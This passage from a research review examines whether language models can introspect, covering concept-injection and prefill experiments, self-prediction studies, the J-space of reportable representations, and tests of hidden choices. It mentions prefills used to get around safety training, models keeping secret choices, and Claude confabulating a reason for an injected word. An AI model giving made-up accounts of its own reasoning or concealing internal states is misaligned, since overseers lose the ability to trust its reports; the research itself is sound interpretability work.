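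Their own test may be too hard, though. A model can correctly answer "Which sentence is better English?" from what it knows about English, without consulting its own probabilities. They also didn't train the models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models did so poorly before training.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the two results together as evidence that models are better at modelling themselves because they can use their own learned abstractions, but not as evidence that they are explicitly aware of how they process anything. This seems the right reading of Binder and colleagues' experiment, which rewards a model for correct output regardless of how the model produces it.

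### Reporting the weights behind a choice

To test whether models can report what drives their decisions, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 invented agents. One agent was Macbeth, who was shopping for a condo. Each agent had five random weights between −100 and 100 for things like floor area and ceiling height, and chose whichever option *o* had the larger total

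ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

where each ω is a weight and each *o* with a number is the option's score on that attribute. The models learned from 50 choices per agent and never saw the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues used a further set of choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The correlation between reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which hadn't learned the agents' preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people like in a condo can't explain the result.

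The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest value observed in people, about 0.80. The models also became better at reporting the weights they used for agents whose preferences they had never been trained on. These results are consistent with the idea that Haiku explains addition badly because ordinary training never rewards it for explaining its own method.

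However, the experiment lacks the comparison that would show privileged access. The original models had never seen the agents' choices, so they had less information than the trained models. Another model trained on the same 5,000 choices might report the weights just as well. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect, and they say that learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them. The models also reported the weights while playing Macbeth, and a model could learn that Macbeth likes high ceilings without representing itself as the one who chooses.

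*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does compare a model's explanations of itself with other models' explanations of it. The models were trained to explain computations inside a target model, such as what its features respond to and what happens when researchers patch its activations. The target explained itself better than other models did, even more capable ones. The other models did better the more they resembled the target, so similarity matters here too. Because the explanations concern internal processes and not just answers, this is the most relevant positive result for a case like Haiku's addition.

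### Mixed results in 2026

Later comparisons have not settled whether models have privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its further behaviour. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. This held even for Gemma 3, which doesn't write out reasoning before it answers, so the advantage can't come only from access to a reasoning trace. But the study didn't test explanations by other models from the same family, which might have helped just as much.

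*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model could predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. Their predictions improved greatly with training, so self-prediction can improve a great deal without privileged access to the model's own internal states.

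In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. When they saw a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted those rates from the same records with a correlation of 0.28. It may be better at interpreting the records, but any useful private information the models had about these tendencies wasn't enough to make up the difference.

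These results are fairly consistent if a model's privileged access to itself depends on the question. A model can work out a one-word answer internally and report something about it, and training can help it describe some internal processes. Broad tendencies are harder for it to report, because a single run through the layers can't simulate behaviour across many situations. An outsider with a good record of that behaviour may therefore know as much as the model does. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tries to give the model an advantage by asking about arbitrary preferences, which are hard to predict from general knowledge.

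Predicting its own answers more accurately than an outsider can may still not show that a model is introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires a second-order representation, which is a representation of another of the model's own states. A model that classifies a review as positive uses its hidden states but doesn't report on them. By this standard, self-simulation can give privileged access without introspection. The model's representation of "Fuji" would be about a mountain rather than about the model's own state, and the model would only need to find the second letter of the name.

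Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which Llama models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, predicted one set of labels at least as well as the models did. When Singh and colleagues made another set of labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. The outsider in a test of privileged access can therefore be much simpler than a language model.

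### What a wrong explanation leaves open

Haiku's account of carrying is evidence that it has a poor model of how it adds, or at least doesn't use a good one when it explains itself. It doesn't follow that Haiku has no representation of itself. The student in Levelt's interview example knew he was answering, although he was unaware of how he put the sentence together.

Haiku might likewise represent 95 as its own answer, not the user's, without having any information about lookup features. Of the four claims about plans, it could be right about authorship and wrong about how it directed the process. A model could also describe the computation correctly without representing it as its own, so an accurate description wouldn't establish authorship. Experiments that replace a model's words or inject concepts into its activations test authorship more directly, because they can separate what the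 model was going to write from what appears in the text.

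## Whether a model can tell an intended output from an inserted one

Users and researchers can prefill a chat model's answer, which means inserting words as if the model had written them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used prefills to test whether Claude models can tell a word they meant to write from one that someone else inserted.

### An inserted word

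Lindsey gave models a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asked them to say immediately which word it brought to mind. He then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

A model could reach that verdict by rereading the sentence, working out what it would have said, and finding that "bread" is unlikely. Or it could use its activations from before the answer, which contain a prediction of what it was about to say. To test which one the model uses, Lindsey changed those activations but not the text. He recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other topics. He then added the resulting direction while the model processed the sentence about the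 painting, a method he calls concept injection.

With the injection, the models were less likely to say that the inserted word was unintended. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 said it had meant to say "bread" and explained why it had thought of the word, then backed away from that explanation. The text was the same with and without the injection, so a model that relied only on the text should have given the same answer both times. The change suggests that the model also uses its earlier activations.

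Lindsey tested 50 random sentence-word pairs. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and smaller in many others. He compared each model's largest effect across layers and injection strengths, and he counted an answer as accepting the word even if the model later retracted it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some models can use their earlier state in this way, but not that they usually do.

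### What else could change the verdict

An injection might confuse a model or make it more agreeable, so Lindsey also injected unrelated concepts and compared the results with whichever control produced fewer apologies. He also injected the matching concept after the inserted word, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant that word, but this did not have a similar effect. If the injection only made the model favour bread or say yes, it should have worked at that later point too.

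The model's apology could also be a learned response. People use prefills to get around safety training, so developers train Claude to resist them, and a model may learn to apologise whenever its last answer looks odd. That could explain the wording of the apology, but not why the model's verdict changes when the text stays the same. The model's reasons for accepting the word are much less trustworthy, because it gave a story about why "bread" had come to mind when the real cause was the injection.

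It is harder to rule out that the model only judges whether the word suits its context. The injection acts on the words of the sentence, so it may make the sentence about the painting seem related to bread. The model would then accept "bread" for the same reason that it would accept "frame". Lindsey checked whether the models could still repeat the sentence, but a model could repeat it word for word and still associate it with bread. A better test would inject the concept only at the last token before the answer, where the model predicts what it will say.

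Even a model that consults its earlier prediction can detect only whether the word matches it. If the sampling software happens to pick a word to which the model gave a low probability, the check gives the same result as if an experimenter had inserted that word, so the model has the same reason to report it as unintended.

Lindsey suggests that attention heads may detect an inserted word by comparing it with the model's earlier prediction. This check is useful in any text, because whether the last word was surprising helps predict what comes next. A model could therefore learn it without representing itself.

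### Noticing an injected concept

In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether they detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Injecting a concept tends to make a model talk about it anyway, so he counted a success only if the model reported a thought before or while naming the concept.

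At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials. Without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The result doesn't seem to reflect a general tendency to say yes, because the same injections did not make the models more likely to agree with claims such as that humans can breathe underwater. The models also don't seem to claim detection just to mention the concept. When Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still reported the injected thought in 18 percent of trials.

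The model's answers depend heavily on the question asked. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the detection test on large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they tended to make up common, concrete words instead. Similarly, when Lindsey injected random directions at high strength, Opus 4.1 detected them in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it reported had no clear pattern.

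*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how open models detect an injected concept. The concept activates certain features in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress later features that would otherwise promote the answer "No". Macar, one of the paper's first authors, reports that base models lack this ability and that it is strongest when a model answers as the Assistant, the character that developers train it to play.

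A detector of unusual activations is of limited use for reporting a plan. A planned rhyme is a normal part of the model's processing, so the detector should not flag it. And a detector that can't identify the concept couldn't show whether the planned rhyme is "near" or "beer".

Some information about an injected concept can survive, though. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model's written answers denied any injection, but its intermediate layers contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percent. Its answers about which of nine concepts they had injected then carried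 1.05 bits of information, compared with the about 3.2 bits needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to a state.

### Which representations a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find out what makes a representation reportable. For each token in the vocabulary, they looked for the direction in a model's activations that makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later, on average across many texts. At layer *l*, they compute

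Jₗ = the average of ∂**x**_final(*t*′) / ∂**x**ₗ(*t*), over 1,000 texts and all positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

where **x**ₗ(*t*) is the residual stream at layer *l* and position *t*. Multiplying Jₗ by the matrix that turns final states into token scores gives one direction per token. The J-space consists of combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25 at a time.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-space. When the researchers swapped the directions for soccer and rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

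The researchers then took concept directions made by Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the direction's variance. Swapping it still brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from changing the J-space at later layers, the remainder's effect disappeared.

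Some of this is true by construction, because the J-space is defined by its effect on what the model writes. The more informative finding is that a model can use information without holding it in the J-space. To break lines of text at the right width, for instance, Claude has to keep track of how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this, but they did when the researchers asked how long a line was. A plan could similarly guide a line of verse without being in a form the model can report.

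The J-space can also influence false reports. When the researchers injected nothing but prefilled an answer claiming to have detected an injected thought, the model was most likely to name "elephant", a word that had already appeared in its J-space while it processed the question. Injecting "lightning" there made it name lightning instead. Because the prefilled answer already claims a detection, this test doesn't require the model to notice an injection, but it shows that a report can depend on a particular earlier state. Attention seems to carry the information forward. Disabling the 1 percent of attention heads that best relay J-space content cut how often the model reported the injected concept from 54 to 9 percent, while disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

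### A planned rhyme in reportable form

Gurnee and colleagues also studied a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", Claude writes "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" is already in the J-space at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" there, the line ended in "morning light".

The exchange applied at every position, so it could have changed the last word directly. The change from "coming" to "morning" is better evidence of planning because it happened before the rhyme. Still, this is one example, and "morning light" is a stock phrase.

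The exchange shows that Claude held the planned word in a form it could report, but not that it would report it. To test that, an experimenter could stop the model after "Prepared to face the" and ask which word it planned to end the line with. Anyone who had read about the soldier might guess "fight", so the experimenter would have to exchange the planned word for "light" earlier in the line. Turning the intervention off before asking would keep it from directly pushing the model to answer "light".

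### Thinking of one thing while writing another

Planning involves representing one word while writing others, and models can also do this on request. Lindsey asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured how closely their activations on the sentence matched the direction for that word.

The match was stronger when he told the models to think about aquariums than when he told them not to, but it was slightly above the baseline even when he told them not to. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction to do so. All the models showed the basic pattern, whatever their ability. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the text.

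The word "aquariums" is in the prompt, so attention can easily copy it to later positions. To explain the difference between the two instructions, Lindsey suggests that the instruction to think about a word marks it as worth attending to, and that models developed this mechanism to handle requests to talk about a topic.

Copying words from the instruction can't explain everything Gurnee and colleagues found. When they asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the J-space, although the instruction named only the category. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. The model can evidently do some work on a task silently while it writes about something else.

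Words such as "thinking", "focused" and "imagery" appeared alongside the fruit. They might represent the model's own mental activity, but they could equally describe the task the user had set.

### Choosing something and keeping it secret

In these tests, the user tells the model what to think about. Making a silent choice is harder, because the model has to pick something itself and keep to it.

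*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes such a test with two models. Researchers showed the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. The models' later answers were spread across all ten, with no sign of a particular choice made in that run. When the researchers wrote a choice into the context, such as number 8, that option received about 99.9 percent of the probability. The result shows that telling a model to make a hidden choice may not be enough to get it to make one, but, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show that models can't keep a hidden choice.

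Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested secret choices in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, using a game where the model picks a word and answers guesses about its letters. Partway through, they copied the conversation into several branches. They asked the model to reveal its word in one branch, and in the others whether the word was another candidate that fitted the clues. A model that had settled on a word should confirm that word and reject the rest. Standard chat models failed at every size, while models with a private memory that carried over between turns became consistent.

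Baldelli and colleagues also argue that a model is bound to fail if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose the clues so far fit both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses the letter T. The right reply is yes if the secret is "cat" and no if it is "car". But the model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

This shows only that a model can't hold different secrets after identical conversations. It could still choose the same secret each time. Its activations at "Let's play Hangman!" could represent "cat", and attention could retrieve that choice later, as it can retrieve a rhyme sound represented at a line break. The model would then answer consistently, although the player still couldn't tell whether the secret was "cat" or "car". The failures in the experiment are evidence about how current models behave, but they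 don't follow from the architecture.

Consistent answers wouldn't prove that a model had kept a choice in mind, either. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that when researchers asked dozens of models to name a tree, 94 percent of the answers were "oak". A model that had never chosen a tree could therefore seem to remember one by answering "oak" each time. To distinguish memory from a default answer, an experimenter could inject "willow" when the model is supposed to choose, stop the injection, and ask about the tree several turns later.

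Models seem to make silent choices shortly before they act on them. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) covers cases where two documents support different answers to a question. While a Qwen model formed its answer, a single direction showed almost perfectly which document it was following, but probes at the end of the prompt did much worse. The model may therefore have chosen late, although a probe at one position could also miss a choice stored elsewhere.

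*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines a model as committed from the first point before its answer at which it favours the eventual answer by a sufficient margin and after which its preference doesn't change. By this definition, Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have committed to "rabbit" at the line break, because "habit" was active there too. A model can begin to plan before it settles on one outcome, but a secret number is of use only once the model has settled on it.

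### Whose word it is

These experiments support the claims about guidance and word content much better than the claim about authorship, and they provide very little support for the claim about direction. An earlier state can affect both what a model writes and its later answers about a word, and that state can identify the word fairly specifically.

The prefill test comes closest to testing authorship, because the model's answer states whether it meant the word. But the check the model seems to use could work for any speaker. If a character in a story looked at a painting and said "bread", a model could compare the word with its earlier prediction and conclude that the character had misspoken. Lindsey leaves open how far models tie internal states to the Assistant rather than to the user or anyone else in the text. Repeating the experiment with a word spoken by the user would show whether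 the injection made the model just as likely to answer that the user had meant "bread".

Gurnee and colleagues found a signal more specific to the Assistant. They asked Claude questions with no agreed right answer, such as whether to favor better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then prefilled the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space immediately after the inserted choice. This signal was much weaker when they prefilled the option Claude preferred, a factual error, or a choice that was out of character for another person, such as a cost-of-living campaigner choosing higher food prices. It was also much weaker in the base model.

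The signal therefore seems to depend on the Assistant's own preferences, which later training helps to establish. This is some evidence that the model represents the Assistant's point of view, but objecting to a choice is different from recognising that someone else made it. In 88 percent of cases Claude then argued for the inserted option, while it almost never argued for the factual errors or the other person's mistaken choices. The base model also has a J-space but no comparable Assistant point of view, so a model can have reportable representations without anything that resembles a self.

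The most suggestive result about direction comes from asking Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept nearly always appeared in the J-space anyway. "Damn" also appeared there in 82 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent in the base model, and a word beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 percent, compared with 17 percent. Neither appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept.

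A state that registers a loss of control over one's thoughts would be part of what Metzinger's epistemic agent model requires. But suppression almost always failed, so there were hardly any successes for comparison, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that words such as "damn" might be a reaction to the instruction itself. Lindsey likewise says his experiments don't directly show that a model represents its own state as a state, for example as "a thought about bread" rather than just bread. For "damn" to count as evidence of direction, it would have to disappear when Claude succeeded in suppressing the thought, and changing it would have to affect what Claude did next.
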